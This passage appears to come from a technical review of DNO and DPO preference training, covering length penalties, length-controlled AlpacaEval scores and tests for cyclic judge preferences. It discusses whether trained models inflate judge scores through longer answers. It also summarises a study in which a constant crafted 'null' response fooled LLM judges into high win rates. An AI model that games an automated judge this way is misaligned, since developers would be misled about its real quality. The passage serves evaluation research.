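Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. With $g$ again the gap between the two log-ratios and $|y|$ the number of tokens in a response, the loss on a pair becomes

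$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta g + \alpha\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big)\Big).$$

The extra term accounts for part of the preference through length, which leaves less for the policy to learn. At the start of training, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5 under ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.27, and one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. Adding the term kept answers much closer to their original length, with little or no loss in win rate. It would be easy to add to DNO, whose loss has the same form, but neither research team tried it.

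### What length can explain

Longer answers raise the raw win rate, and the length adjustment removes much but not all of this effect. When Dubois and colleagues asked models for as much detail as possible, the LC win rate rose by 3.6 points for GPT-4-0613 and 5.0 for Claude 2.1, and fell by 0.5 for Mixtral. The DNO students gained between 11.7 and 22.3 points. Unless training exploits length much better than a simple prompt does, the length effect that remains after the adjustment explains only a minor part of these gains.

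The four runs in the table also show no clear link between length and LC gain. Mistral's answers grew more than fivefold, yet it had the smallest gain. The re-implementation's sampling experiment provides stronger evidence. The Llama student's answers averaged 2,700 characters in the run with three student answers per prompt, compared with 5,324 in the run with five. The three-answer run still had a slightly higher LC win rate and almost the same raw win rate. Most of the gain therefore did not require very long answers, although these were single runs and the number of training pairs also differed.

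The adjustment can fail in other ways. Dubois and colleagues constructed a case in which they cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left only the good ones intact. The regression attributed part of the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on the length coefficient to prevent this, but the adjusted win rate was still 12.2%.

This kind of judge can fail much more badly on text that isn't ordinary writing. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model" that gives the same specially crafted response to every instruction. A person would see at once that the response answers nothing, but it had a raw win rate of 76.9% and an LC win rate of 86.5%, because the adjustment added almost ten points for its short length. The best verified model on the leaderboard at the time had an LC win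 rate of 57.5%. The same approach scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 83.0 on Arena-Hard, so adding another benchmark with the same kind of judge would not have exposed it.

This result shows that a high LC win rate doesn't prove the answers are good. It isn't evidence that DNO students cheat, because Zheng and colleagues set out to confuse the judge. When they merely asked it for a high rating, the win rate stayed below 1%.

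A developer could separate length from the other explanations by running DNO with the per-token penalty and holding the student near its starting length. If the LC gain remained, length would not be its cause. Comparing answers of matched length would be easier, but it would leave out the prompts where the student always writes much more than its opponent.

### Human raters and cyclic preferences

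None of the published DNO runs used human raters. Dubois and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's LC ranking of models agrees closely with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but they used the default judge and opponent, and few of the many models they ranked had trained on the judge's grades. Tsai and colleagues changed both the judge and the opponent. Blind human comparisons of a student's answers before and after DNO would test the improvement without relying on GPT-4's grades, although people can also favour long answers.

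No run tested cyclic preferences either, though they are the reason for treating training as a game. Tsai and colleagues use a theorem about randomly generated preferences to support the claim that cycles are common. Neither they nor Rosset and colleagues measured how often cycles occur in GPT-4's or people's preferences.

AlpacaEval is unsuited to detecting preference cycles, because it compares every model with one opponent and a cycle needs at least three answers. The length-controlled version also rules out cycles by assumption. With the length difference set to zero, its regression gives each model a single score on each instruction and predicts the win rate only from the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

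In the re-implementation, which used two opponents, offline DPO raised the Llama student's raw win rate against GPT-4o by 2.1 points but lowered it against GPT-4-0613 by 8.1 points. If each model had one fixed score, the better model would do better against both opponents, so this reversal hints at a cycle in the preferences. But the 2.1-point gain is within the noise, and scores that vary from prompt to prompt could produce the same reversal without a cycle.

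Counting cycles among single verdicts would exaggerate how often the judge's underlying preferences are cyclic. Suppose Bradley-Terry scores explain a judge's preferences perfectly, and the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. It then prefers A to C 84% of the time. With one verdict per pair, the three verdicts still form a cycle by chance in about 15% of cases.

A better test uses probabilities, which AlpacaEval's judge already returns. For three answers to one prompt, a researcher could get the judge's probability for each pair in both orders, average the log-odds to cancel any preference for the first position, and add the averages around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A). If each log-odds were the difference between two answers' scores, the sum would be zero apart from noise. With human judges, the researcher would need many votes on each pair to estimate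 these probabilities. If the sums were close to zero for the answers that students write, a single score per answer would describe the preferences well, and the Nash policy would offer no advantage over maximizing that score.
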